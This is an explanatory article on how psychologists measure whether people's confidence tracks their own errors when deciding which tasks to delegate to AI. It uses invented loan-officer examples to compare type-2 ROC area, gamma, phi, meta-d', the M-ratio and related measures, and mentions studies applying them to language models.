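# Measuring whether people know what they know when they delegate to AI: type-2 signal detection and its limits

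## What is metaknowledge, and why does delegation depend on it?

Metaknowledge is a person's knowledge of what they can and cannot answer correctly. A student who leaves an exam knowing which three questions she got wrong has a good deal of it. Psychologists usually treat it as part of metacognition, the capacity to reflect on and steer one's own thinking. Metacognition became a prominent subject in the 1970s and 1980s through work on children's learning and on memory (Katyal and Fleming, 2024, *The future of metacognition research*). Psychologists' tools for measuring metaknowledge come largely from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell two kinds of thing apart. More recently, researchers who study how people share work with artificial intelligence (AI) have become interested in metaknowledge because delegation, a common way of sharing work, depends heavily on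 it.

Suppose a loan officer has to predict whether each of a number of applicants will repay. She reads each applicant's file, then either writes down her own prediction or passes the file to an AI. If she passes it on, the AI's prediction is recorded as hers without her seeing it first, and she cannot take the file back. Each file is an item, and passing one on in this way is delegation.

The loan officer example comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an experimental study in which real-estate agents and finance professionals divided predictions between themselves and an AI on these terms. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, used the same arrangement for sorting photographs into categories. Participants could press a button to delegate instead of choosing a category, and the AI's hidden answer then counted, and paid, as their own. Delegation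 here differs from taking advice, where someone sees the AI's answer and can notice that it looks odd compared with her own. The loan officer knows at best how often the AI is right across the whole stack, and that figure is the same for every file. She may have a hunch about which files suit a machine, but her own understanding of the case is the main thing she can observe changing from one file to the next.

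Her choice affects accuracy only on files where either she or the AI, but not both, would be right. Delegating one of these files gains a correct answer if the AI is right and loses one if she would have been.

Fügener and colleagues give three conditions for a human and an AI to do better together than the better of the two does alone. Their strengths must be complementary, so that each gets some items right that the other gets wrong. The delegator must recognise these strengths item by item. The delegator must also follow a sound rule for handing items over.

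They argue that people and AI have complementary strengths because of what the economist David Autor calls Polanyi's paradox, which is that people often cannot state the rules they use to solve a problem. Programmers therefore cannot copy those rules into a machine. The machine learns its own rules from data, and the two sets of rules should work better on different items. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee complementary strengths, because different rules can still fail on the same item. A forged payslip, for example, may fool both the officer and the AI. The overlap in errors therefore needs to be checked for each task.

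On recognition, they hold that information about the partner helps but that the ability to judge oneself, which they call metaknowledge, matters most. They therefore propose that people do an item themselves if they are certain of the answer and delegate it if they are not. They argue that delegating an item one cannot do never lowers the score, however poor the partner. This holds for items the officer would get wrong, but people who feel unsure are often right, and if she delegates an item she would have got right, she loses a correct answer whenever the AI errs. How well the rule works therefore depends on how closely people's certainty matches whether they are right, which is the reason to measure it.

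### Telling two kinds of thing apart

Signal detection theory applies wherever someone has to sort cases into two classes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the examples of previously seen and new words, guilty and innocent defendants, and faulty and sound goods. One class is called signal and the other noise, terms that come from experiments on perception. For the loan officer, the signal is an applicant who will default and the noise is an applicant who will repay.

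Each file leaves her with an impression of risk, which the theory treats as a single number. Defaulters seem riskier on average, but some look solid on paper and some good payers look shaky. The two spreads of impressions therefore overlap, and she can't separate them completely, however careful she is. She sets a criterion and answers "will default" whenever her impression is above it. That answer is a hit if the person is a real defaulter and a false alarm if the person would have repaid. Letting a defaulter through is a miss, and letting a good payer through is a correct rejection.

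Some numbers from Stanislaw and Todorov show how the measure of skill works. Suppose impressions follow a normal curve with mean 0 for people who will repay and mean 2 for defaulters, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the criterion stands at 0.5. Then 93.32% of defaulters lie above it, and so do 30.85% of good payers. Those are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An experimenter sees only these two rates, since the impressions are private, and has to work back from them to the distance between the curves. The formula is

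d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.9332) is 1.5, because 93.32% of the curve lies below 1.5 standard deviations above its mean. Here d' (pronounced "d-prime") comes to 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, exactly the distance between the two means. A d' of 0 would mean that she cannot tell defaulters from good payers at all.

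Now suppose her manager complains that she turns away too many good customers, and she moves her criterion up to 1. Her hit rate falls to 84.13% and her false-alarm rate to 15.87%. The z-values become 1 and −1, so d' is still 2. She is no better at telling defaulters from good payers, only less ready to predict default. Yet if the stack holds equal numbers of each, her share of correct predictions has risen from about 81% to 84%. Percentage correct depends on both how well a person can tell the two groups apart and where she sets her criterion, while d' is meant to measure only the first.

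A companion measure, c, gives the position of her criterion. It is the average of the two z-values with the sign reversed, so it moves from −0.5 (a leaning towards "default") to 0 (no leaning) when she shifts the criterion. Shifting the criterion leaves d' unchanged only if both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that if either assumption fails, d' will change with the criterion even though the overlap between the curves has not changed.

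### From the item to one's own answer

The officer's answer about an applicant ("she will default") is a type-1 decision. A type-2 judgement is a judgement of whether that decision is correct, or would be, and is usually given as a confidence rating. Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner extended the analysis to these judgements in 1959, and Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, credit them with the name "type 2". The officer is now detecting their own correctness, so correct answers are the signal, errors are the noise, and "I'm confident" takes the place of "will default".

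| The officer's prediction | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (a type-1 hit or correct rejection) | Type-2 hit | Type-2 miss |
| Wrong (a type-1 miss or false alarm) | Type-2 false alarm | Type-2 correct rejection |

If she wrongly predicts that a good payer will default, but knows that she is guessing, she has made a type-1 false alarm and a type-2 correct rejection, since she was right to doubt her answer. That is a fine outcome for delegation, because low confidence is her cue to hand the file over. The harmful outcomes are the type-2 false alarm, where she keeps a file she will get wrong, and the type-2 miss, where she may give away one she would have got right.

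Even if an officer always gives the answer she thinks is more likely, her confidence can carry information about whether she is correct, because some of her answers are more likely to be right than others. In the picture of the two curves, with her criterion at 1, she answers "will default" for an impression of 1.1 and for an impression of 2.5. In a stack with equal numbers of both kinds of applicant, that answer is right about 55% of the time at 1.1 and about 95% of the time at 2.5. If her confidence grew with the distance between impression and criterion, it would be a usable guide to her own errors. According to Katyal and Fleming, it remains an open question whether human confidence works like that or also takes account of how noisy the evidence is.

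Type 2 differs from type 1 in one respect. Applicants default or repay regardless of the officer's judgment, so the experimenter can choose how many of each to include in the stack. The experimenter can't fix the number of correct and wrong answers in the same way, because the officer produces them. A better officer makes fewer errors, and different ones, so any measure of how well people spot their own errors may also reflect how good they are at the task.

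### Monitoring and control

Knowing that an answer is shaky is different from doing something about it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives the standard account of this difference, which divides thinking into two levels. At the object-level, the officer reads the file, recalls similar applicants and works out a prediction. At the meta-level, she keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level. Control is the influence that flows back down, which can start an action, continue it or end it. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking tells you nothing about the other end of the line, so control has to rely on monitoring for information.

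Delegation is an act of control, and *Knowing (Not) to Know* treats it as one. The officer stops her own work on the file and sends it elsewhere because of what she has learned from monitoring. In the terms of Fügener and colleagues, recognising one's strengths is mainly monitoring, while following a sound rule is control. Either can fail without the other. An officer might know which files are beyond her and keep them anyway because she enjoys the work or dislikes the machine. Another might consistently hand over every file she doubts and still do badly because she doubts the wrong files. Type-2 measures assess monitoring, so they cannot detect an officer's failure to act on what she knows. A study of delegation has to look at her choices separately.

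The timing of the judgement complicates this a little. Nelson and Narens distinguish retrospective judgements, such as confidence in an answer already given, from prospective judgements about an answer not yet given. Their example of a quick prospective judgement is a quiz-show contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer comes to mind. Laboratory studies of confidence often use retrospective ratings. Delegation is formally prospective, since the officer hands the file over instead of answering. In practice, she may have privately settled on an answer before deciding whether to delegate, or she may have glanced at the file and given up. Her judgement of whether she would have been right may be better informed in one case than in the other.

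A confidence rating is a report on oneself, and it can be mistaken. Nelson and Narens suggest treating introspection as an optician treats a telescope under test, comparing the view through it with a known object to find out what it gets right and where it distorts. Confidence ratings can be tested in the same way, by comparing them with the list of which answers were correct.

### Skill, sensitivity and bias

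The table of confidence and correctness reflects three separate things. Skill is how well the person does the task. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to give high or low confidence regardless of correctness. Fleming and Lau complain that researchers often conflate sensitivity with bias. The mistake is easy to make with raw confidence ratings because, as *Building worlds of your own* points out, they reflect both.

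An invented example shows how they differ. Ines is the loan officer, and three colleagues each differ from her in only one respect. All four read 1,000 files and hand over every file they don't feel confident about.

| Officer | Difference from Ines | Would get right | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | Files handed over | Of these, would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | – | 700 | 80% | 30% | 350 | 140 |
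| Karim | more skill | 850 | 80% | 30% | 275 | 170 |
| Ben | no sensitivity | 700 | 65% | 65% | 350 | 245 |
| Rosa | higher bias | 700 | 95% | 60% | 155 | 35 |

Karim knows more about lending than Ines does, and his confidence is exactly as informative as hers. Like her, he catches 70% of his errors. But he makes so few that most of the files he hands over are ones he would have got right, so he needs a better AI than Ines does to benefit from delegating. Someone like Karim is hard to find in practice. Fleming and Lau note that the same person tends to show higher sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one, so skill and sensitivity usually rise together unless an experimenter holds one constant.

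Ben is as good at lending as Ines, feels confident exactly as often, and delegates the same number of files, so his problem doesn't show in those totals. He gets 70% of the files he keeps right, and he would have got 70% of the delegated files right too. He would do no worse if he chose which files to delegate at random.

Rosa's inner ranking of the files, from surest to most doubtful, is the same as Ines's, but she calls herself confident further down the list. Of the 155 files she gives up, 120 are real errors, but she keeps another 180 errors, while Ines keeps 90. Her generous ratings may also worsen her calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of a well-calibrated person who reports 75% confidence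 and is right 75% of the time.

If Rosa can grade her confidence finely enough, a manager could tell her to keep only the files she feels surest about. That would raise her cut-off to match Ines's, and the two would then delegate the same files. No such instruction would help Ben, because wherever he puts his cut-off, he is equally likely to be right about the files on either side of it.

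## How do you measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones?

A useful measure should give a low score to Ben, whose confidence is unrelated to his errors, and it shouldn't give Rosa a lower score just because she calls herself confident more readily than Ines does. This is hard if officers only report whether they are confident, since each may have a different threshold for saying so. Researchers therefore ask people to rate their confidence on a scale with several levels and examine the results at every possible threshold.

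Dana, a fifth loan officer whose numbers are also invented, predicts the outcomes of 100 files with no AI to hand them to. She rates her confidence in each prediction from 1 (a guess) to 4 (certain), and she gets 70 right.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Right answers at this level or higher | Wrong answers at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 4 | 36 of 70 (0.51) | 4 of 30 (0.13) |
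| 3 | 17 | 8 | 53 of 70 (0.76) | 12 of 30 (0.40) |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 64 of 70 (0.91) | 21 of 30 (0.70) |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 70 of 70 (1.00) | 30 of 30 (1.00) |

The confidence levels must be ordered, but they don't need a particular unit. In *Knowing that you know that you know?*, Sherman and Seth (2024) had people judge which side of a screen showed more dots and then predict their "exam grade" for that judgement, from A to D. Those grades would work in the table as well as Dana's numbers do.

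### The type-2 ROC curve

Suppose Dana counts as confident only when she gives a 4. Her type-2 hit rate, the share of right answers given with confidence, is then 0.51, and her type-2 false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers given with confidence, is 0.13. If a 3 also counts, the rates rise to 0.76 and 0.40, and if a 2 also counts, they rise to 0.91 and 0.70. Plotting hit rate (vertical) against false-alarm rate (horizontal) gives three points. Straight lines join them to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

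The result is the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Ben's curve would run along the diagonal, because at any cut-off he is as likely to be confident when wrong as when right. Dana's curve is above the diagonal, and the area under her curve, called AUROC2, measures how far above. Her points divide that area into four vertical strips, each with an area equal to its width times its average height. From left to right, the areas are 0.034, 0.170, 0.251 and 0.287, so her AUROC2 is 0.742. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

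The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen right answer of Dana's has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Her 70 right and 30 wrong answers make 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 1,341 pairs and the lower rating in 326, and the other 433 are ties. Adding half the ties to the 1,341 gives 1,557.5, and dividing by 2,100 gives 0.742 again. Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, prove that the two definitions agree.

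Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, score language models with the same area under the curve. They also test the same ability without a rating scale, by giving the model a pair of questions and having it pick the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

Some researchers have computed d' from one type-2 hit rate and one type-2 false-alarm rate, but Fleming and Lau explain that d' assumes two normal curves of equal width. Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that type-2 impressions cannot have that shape if the type-1 impressions do. Dana's errors come from the part of each curve that lies on the wrong side of her criterion, and the tail of a bell curve is not bell-shaped. The area under the type-2 curve can be used without assuming any shape. Type-2 curves go back to Clarke, Birdsall and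 Tanner, but Galvin and colleagues worked out mathematically how the curve's form depends on a person's skill and criterion on the task itself.

### Gamma, and what it does with ties

Memory researchers mostly use a different measure, gamma, a coefficient that Goodman and Kruskal published in 1954. Nelson (1984), in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, discussed eight measures then in use for people's sense of whether they know something, and preferred gamma. According to Higham and Higham, he preferred it for practical reasons: it needs only an order among the ratings, can reach its maximum of 1 under most circumstances, and works for tables with any number of confidence levels. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) credits his review with making gamma the standard index.

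Gamma uses the same pairs as the area. Call a pair concordant if the right answer has the higher rating and discordant if the wrong answer has it. Then

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant) = (1,341 − 326) / (1,341 + 326) = 0.61

on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. This is more than Dana's area would suggest. Without ties, gamma would be exactly twice the area minus 1, and for an area of 0.742 that is 0.48. The numerator is 1,015 either way. Dividing it by all 2,100 pairs gives 0.48, and dividing it by the 1,667 untied pairs gives 0.61.

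Dropping the ties assumes that a finer scale would have split them as favourably as the other pairs, about four to one. That is too generous, because tied pairs are the ones where Dana's confidence in the two answers was close. Counting each tie as half is too strict. Among the answers she rates 3, Dana probably felt a little surer of the right ones than the wrong ones, so a finer scale would have put the right answer ahead in more than half of those ties.

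Higham and Higham measured both errors in 36 simulated experiments for which they had set the true value themselves. Each experiment had 100,000 virtual participants who rated 100 items. Gamma was generally too high when computed from pairs and too low when computed from the area. The area-based estimate was closer to the true value in 31 of the 36 experiments. In most of the exceptions, the virtual participants gave high ratings freely and their confidence was not very informative.

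The inflation gets worse as the scale gets coarser. If Dana's levels are merged into two, 3–4 and 1–2, her gamma rises to 0.65 even though her ratings now give the experimenter less information, while her area falls to 0.68. This matters for delegation. In an extreme case, an officer with the same 70 right answers might say "sure" 40 times, always correctly, and "unsure" 60 times. Her gamma is a perfect 1 because no pair is discordant. But if she hands over all 60 files she is unsure of, she gives up 30 that she would have got right. Her area is only 0.79 because it also counts pairs of right and wrong answers that are both rated "unsure".

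Gamma is also undefined when someone gives every answer the same rating, because every pair is then a tie. *The Relationship between Dispositional Mindfulness and Relative Accuracy of Judgments of Learning*, a study of how well people predict their own memory, left out five people because gamma was undefined on more than three of their six lists. Gamma can also be undefined because a person's memory results don't vary, which reveals little about self-knowledge. But a person who rates everything alike gives a manager no way to choose which files to delegate, and researchers studying delegation would want to count that person. The area under the curve includes them, with a score of 0.5.

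Critics' main complaint about gamma is that it mixes sensitivity with bias. In simulations from 2009, Masson and Rotello found that gamma changes with people's readiness to give high ratings, so two groups can differ in gamma only because one gives high ratings more readily. Nelson and the signal detection theorist John Swets argued over the choice of measure in the 1980s, and the debate has not fully ended. In 2018, Higham and Higham found that gamma was still by far the most common measure.

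### Two simpler numbers

Dana's average confidence is 3.19 when she is right and 2.23 when she is wrong, a difference of 0.95. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls this difference "discrimination". The phi correlation is the ordinary correlation between her confidence ratings and her results, with right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0. For Dana, it is 0.40.

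Phi and the difference in average confidence both treat the ratings as amounts. If Dana's form had labelled its top level 10 instead of 4, and she had ticked the same boxes, the difference would have been 3.24 and phi 0.38. Her area and gamma would not have changed, because they depend only on the order of the ratings. The difference in average confidence therefore depends on how widely a person spreads their ratings, and someone who only uses the middle of the scale will score low on it however well they recognize their errors.

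Phi is also limited because, on a two-level scale, it can reach 1 only if a person says "sure" exactly as often as they are right. The officer whose 40 "sure" answers were all right has a phi of only 0.53, largely because she is cautious about saying "sure", although her gamma is 1.

### A change in confidence

Now suppose Dana returns from a training course more confident about everything and rates each file one step higher, on a scale extended to 5. The ranking of right answers relative to wrong ones doesn't change, so the area is still 0.742. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes this insensitivity to bias as a key advantage of the area over simple correlations.

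This holds only while the scale has room for her higher ratings. If the form stops at 4, her old 3s join her old 4s at the top, the experimenter can no longer tell them apart, and the area drops to 0.69. How much a change in confidence lowers the area depends on which distinctions disappear, and the drop is greatest on a two-level scale. The table below shows what an experimenter would find if Dana reported only "sure" or "unsure" and drew the line between them in different places, with the full scale for comparison.

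| What Dana calls "sure" | Gamma | Phi | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only level 4 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Levels 2, 3 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| (all four levels reported) | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Her knowledge of her own errors is the same in every row, but all three measures, including the area under the curve, change with where she draws the line between confident and not confident. If a study collects only yes-or-no confidence, reporting an area therefore does little to protect it from bias.

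Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded people's ratings in three large data sets so that the same people looked more or less confident. When they looked more confident, the area under the type-2 ROC curve tended to rise by about half a standard deviation, and gamma tended to fall by slightly more. Phi and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers both rose. So Fleming and Lau's description of the area as "bias-free" is right in theory but only roughly right for ratings on a short scale.

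All four measures described here do respond to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When Rahnev deliberately altered a few ratings, lowering confidence by a point on some right answers and raising it by a point on some wrong ones, all 17 measures in his comparison fell, including these four. It is harder to use them to compare people or conditions that also differ in other ways.

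### Skill and lucky guesses

Skill is the most troublesome of those other differences. An officer with a d' of 0 gets half her predictions right by chance, and she can't tell from her impressions which half. As d' grows, her right answers come from impressions further from the criterion, while her errors stay close to it, so the two become easier to tell apart. An officer who leans towards neither answer monitors herself perfectly if her confidence exactly follows the distance of each impression from her criterion. Under the two-curve model, her area would still rise from 0.66 at a d' of 1, where she gets 69% right, to 0.80 at a d' of 2, where she gets 84% right.

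The area under the type-2 ROC curve also depends on where a person sets their type-1 criterion, as Galvin and colleagues proved. Fleming (2017) concludes in *HMeta-d* that a change in either skill or criterion should change the area, even if the person's self-monitoring is just as efficient as before.

Skill has a large effect on these measures. Rahnev compared easier and harder versions of the same tasks in data from 970 people. All four measures rose on the easier versions, the area by more than two standard deviations and gamma by almost three. An officer who moves to a simpler type of loan may therefore appear to have gained self-knowledge when only the work has changed. Meta-d' and the M-ratio are meant to divide out skill.

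Nelson had recommended gamma partly because he believed it did not depend on performance. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, argue that it does whenever people can guess correctly. They imagine two students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. One knows two answers and the other knows six, and both know exactly which ones they know. The weaker student guesses at eight questions and gets two right, while the stronger student guesses at four and gets one right. Each lucky guess is a right answer with low confidence, so it lowers the student's gamma. The weaker student's gamma averages 0.6 and the stronger student's 0.9.

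In Vuorre and Metcalfe's simulations, gamma did not depend on knowledge when guessing was impossible, but rose steeply with knowledge when guessing was possible. The area had the same problem. Phi varied with knowledge even without guessing. They then looked at six sets of real mathematics tests, each with about 90 students. Students who were better at mathematics also had higher gammas, but by no more than lucky guessing could explain. In a final experiment, the link between ability and gamma appeared with multiple-choice questions but not when students had to write their own answers.

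Their explanation assumes that people who don't know an answer choose at random. An earlier study by Philip Higham provides evidence against this. On admissions-test questions with five options, people's least confident answers were right less than 20% of the time, which is worse than random choice. Vuorre and Metcalfe found that, among their own students, the weakest third were right on 24.6% of their least confident answers, almost exactly the 25% that guessing would give. People seem to guess at random on some tests but not on others. Loan predictions have only two possible answers, so an officer who guesses at random will be right half the time, and the distortion could be larger than in a test with four options.

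### Easy and hard files in one stack

The area may also depend on whether the files are equally hard. Under the two-curve model, an officer who gets 70% of equally hard files right, with no leaning and perfect self-monitoring, should have an area of about 0.67. Dana's is 0.742. With only 30 errors, the difference could be luck, or her files may have varied in difficulty.

Suppose a colleague, Omar, gets 45 of 50 plain files right and 25 of 50 murky ones. Like Dana, he has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. He says "sure" for every plain file and "unsure" for every murky one. His confidence never varies within either group, so he cannot use it to pick out the wrong predictions there. Yet his area over the whole stack is 0.74, almost the same as Dana's. If he had received only murky files, it would have been 0.5.

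Experimenters can create this situation by accident. They often use a staircase, which makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes, to keep everyone's accuracy at the same level. Katyal and Fleming warn that the resulting changes in difficulty can serve as a cue to confidence and inflate the scores.

Whether Omar's 0.74 is inflated depends on what the score is for. If the AI does equally well on plain and murky files, it helps that Omar knows which are murky, because 25 of his 30 errors are on those files and he can hand them over. But he could have learned which files are murky from the folder label, without any sense of his own mistakes. To test for that sense, a researcher has to compute the area separately for plain and murky files, and would get 0.5 for each.

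## What do meta-d' and the M-ratio add?

Scoring plain and murky files separately corrects Omar's area, but it does not remove the area's dependence on skill. For an officer who monitors herself perfectly, the two-curve model gives the exact size of that dependence. Suppose that half the applicants will default, that she leans towards neither answer, and that her confidence exactly follows t, the distance between her impression and her criterion. Her area is the chance that a random right answer lies further out than a random wrong one:

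area = ∫ [φ(t + d'/2) / Φ(−d'/2)] × [Φ(d'/2 − t) / Φ(d'/2)] dt, for t from 0 upwards

φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the share of the area under it that lies below a given point. The first bracket is the density of her wrong answers at distance t, and the second is the share of her right answers that lie beyond t. At a d' of 1, the integral without its two divisors is 0.141 and the divisors multiply to 0.213, so the area is 0.141/0.213, or 0.66. At a d' of 2, the area is 0.107/0.133, or 0.80.

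An area of 0.66 could therefore come from someone who monitors themselves perfectly on hard files or from someone who monitors themselves poorly on easy files. To tell these cases apart, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d' in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. Meta-d' measures a person's self-knowledge in the same units as their skill, so researchers can compare the two directly.

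Putting the type-2 hit and false-alarm rates into the ordinary formula for d' would not achieve this, because type-2 impressions are not normally distributed. For example, a perfect self-monitor might have a d' of 2. If she says "sure" whenever her impression is more than 0.5 from her criterion, her type-2 rates are 0.82 and 0.42, and the formula gives 1.12. If she says it only when the distance is more than 1.5, the rates are 0.37 and 0.04, and the formula gives 1.42. The result changes even though she knows as much about her errors in both cases. Rahnev left an older measure, Kunimoto's a', out of his comparison because it makes similar wrong assumptions about distributions.

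### Working back from confidence to skill

Galvin and colleagues showed that d' and the criterion together determine the type-2 curve of a perfect self-monitor. Fleming and Lau point out that the curves for different values of d' never overlap, so an observed curve corresponds to a single d'. That value is meta-d', the skill a perfect self-monitor would need to produce the ratings the person gave. Dividing meta-d' by the person's real d' gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

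The calculation starts with counts of how often the officer answered "default" and "repay" at each confidence level, separately for defaulters and good payers. A four-level scale gives 16 counts. The researcher calculates d' and c from her answers alone, then fits a model to her confidence ratings. The model describes an officer who monitors herself perfectly, giving higher ratings to impressions further from the criterion. It needs three cut-offs to divide the "default" answers into four confidence levels, and another three for the "repay" answers.

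For any trial value of meta-d' and any position of the six cut-offs, the model predicts how often each rating should follow each combination of applicant and answer. A computer searches for the values that make the observed counts most likely. It maximises

L = product over all 16 cells of (predicted probability of the rating, given applicant and answer)^(observed count)

The search has to hold the officer's leaning constant, because different combinations of skill and leaning could account for the same ratings. It fixes the relative criterion, c' = c/d', at its observed value. An officer with a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.3 has a c' of 0.2. For a candidate meta-d' of 0.9, the criterion is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

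To show what the method detects, Fleming simulated a person with a d' of 2, then added random noise to the impression behind the confidence rating but not to the one behind the answer. The fitted d' stayed at 2, while the M-ratio fell from about 1 to about 0.64.

### Reading the ratio

An officer with a d' of 1.5 gets 77% of her predictions right if she has no leaning. If her meta-d' is 0.9, her M-ratio is 0.6, and her confidence is only as informative as that of a perfect self-monitor who gets 67% right. The area under her type-2 ROC curve is about 0.65, whereas her skill would allow 0.73.

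A ratio of 1 means that her confidence reflects all the information she used to answer. The ratio can exceed 1 if she learns something after answering, for instance that she misread the applicant's income. In the large collection of experiments used in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, the median ratio was about 0.8 among people who had answered at least 400 items and were clearly better than chance.

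Dana's 100 files show how a single ratio can mislead. Suppose half belonged to defaulters, and her accuracy and ratings were about the same for defaulters and non-defaulters. Her d' is then 1.05, the best-fitting meta-d' is about 1.7, and her M-ratio is about 1.6, as if she knew far more about her errors than her predictions reflect.

As with her high area, chance or uneven difficulty could be responsible. In studies with fewer than 200 items per person, *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that 10% of people had ratios above 1.5 and 4% had ratios below zero, which make no sense as a measure of ability. Uneven difficulty can also raise the ratio. On the same assumptions, Omar would have an M-ratio of about 2, although he only knows which files are murky. Rahnev therefore warns against automatically reading a ratio above 1 as extra information, or a ratio below 1 as lost information.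 Unsteady cut-offs between confidence levels can also affect the ratio.

### Does the ratio remove skill?

The M-ratio removes most of the effect of task difficulty on meta-d'. When Rahnev compared easier and harder versions of the same tasks, meta-d' was about 2.5 standard deviations higher on the easier versions, while the M-ratio was about 0.2 lower. The M-ratio rose somewhat when he recoded people's ratings to make them look more confident, though less than meta-d' did.

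Dividing meta-d' by d' works better than subtracting d' from it. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains why with the example of a person who picks confidence ratings at random. Their meta-d' is 0 however good they are at the task, so the ratio is correctly 0 too. But the difference falls as their skill improves, from −1 at a d' of 1 to −2 at a d' of 2.

Because the M-ratio divides by d', small errors in d' change the ratio greatly when d' is close to 0. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1. Even at higher levels of skill, the ratio tends to fall slightly as d' rises. This could be a fault in the measure, or people could have less effort left for monitoring when they put more into the task. The data don't show which.

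Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the method to language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. In three tasks, GPT-5 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Its areas were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.77. Its M-ratios were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83, which do not differ reliably. This suggests that GPT-5 monitored itself about equally well on all three tasks, and that the areas differed mainly because it was better at some tasks than others.

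### Estimating a whole group at once

The usual fitting method works poorly on small data sets. If an officer never gave a 4 to a wrong answer, some cells of her table are empty, and researchers commonly add a small constant to every cell, which can bias the result. They may then enter one M-ratio per person into a statistical test as if every estimate were equally precise.

Fleming designed HMeta-d, a hierarchical Bayesian version of the method, to avoid both steps. It assumes that the M-ratios in a group scatter around a common average, and it estimates the average, the scatter and each person's ratio together. Someone with few or uninformative data gets an estimate closer to the group average and has less influence on that average. The model uses the logarithm of the M-ratio, so ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1.

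Fleming tested HMeta-d on simulated groups of 20 people whose true ratio he had set. With fewer than about 200 items per person, the older methods too often found a group's ratio to differ from its true value. HMeta-d mostly avoided these false positives when each person answered at least about 50 items. However, it does not remove the ratio's dependence on skill. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, the hierarchical ratio fell more steeply as d' rose than the ordinary one did.

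Because each person's estimate depends partly on everyone else's, Fleming warns against taking the individual estimates out of the model and running an ordinary statistical test on them. A researcher who wants to know whether efficient self-monitors delegate better would have to estimate that relationship inside the model. Fleming gives a template, an extended model that estimates how strongly people's efficiency on one task correlates with their efficiency on another.

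### Rival measures

Meta-d' summarises how informative a person's ratings are but does not explain why they are less informative than they could be. Two newer measures come from models that propose explanations. In Shekhar and Rahnev's model, the cut-offs between confidence levels vary randomly from item to item without affecting the answer itself, and meta-noise measures how much they vary. In a model by Boundy-Singer and colleagues, people are unsure how noisy their own impressions are, and meta-uncertainty measures how unsure they are. A higher value of either measure means worse monitoring.

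Both measures depended only weakly on skill in Rahnev's comparison. A researcher can also build different levels of difficulty into these models, which would help with a case like Omar's. But neither model can represent a person who knows more than their answers reflect. People's monitoring scores on the two measures were also barely correlated (0.03 to 0.15 in three data sets), so the measures probably do not capture the same ability. Rahnev expects model-based measures to replace the M-ratio eventually but still recommends the M-ratio as the default. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* introduces another measure that scores people against an ideal observer within a model of how confidence arises.

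Peter Dayan took a different approach in 2023, using information theory. Steyvers and colleagues adapted his framework to measure the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence rating removes. Dana gets 70 of 100 right, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. Knowing her rating lowers this to 0.76 bits on average, a 14% reduction. The calculation doesn't assume normal curves and needs only the ratings and a list of which answers were right. But it doesn't correct for skill. Someone who judged her own answers perfectly would still score close to zero on very hard files, because nearly all her answers would be close to guesses.

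### Tasks that do not fit the model

Meta-d' requires two kinds of item and two possible answers. Loan predictions qualify, but many tasks people might delegate do not. Someone who sorts photographs into ten categories has no single criterion, and mistaking a wolf for a dog is a different kind of error from mistaking it for a boat. A researcher could relabel every answer as "correct" or "incorrect" and fit the model anyway, but the two classes would then be the person's own successes and failures, which are not defined until the person answers. Servajean and Servajean mention this workaround but caution that some of the model's assumptions may then not hold. Some researchers, including Vuorre and Metcalfe, have preferred not to use meta-d' in such settings.

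An estate agent's valuation is almost never exactly right, so the experimenter has to decide how large an error still counts as correct. An agent might be right 80% of the time with a 10% margin but only half the time with a 5% margin, so any measure that sorts answers into right and wrong depends on the margin chosen. Open questions have no fixed set of answers, though someone can usually judge whether a given answer is correct.

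For tasks that do not fit the two-choice model, Fleming suggests using the area under the type-2 curve. Steyvers and colleagues used both this area and their information measure on multiple-choice, numerical and open-ended questions.

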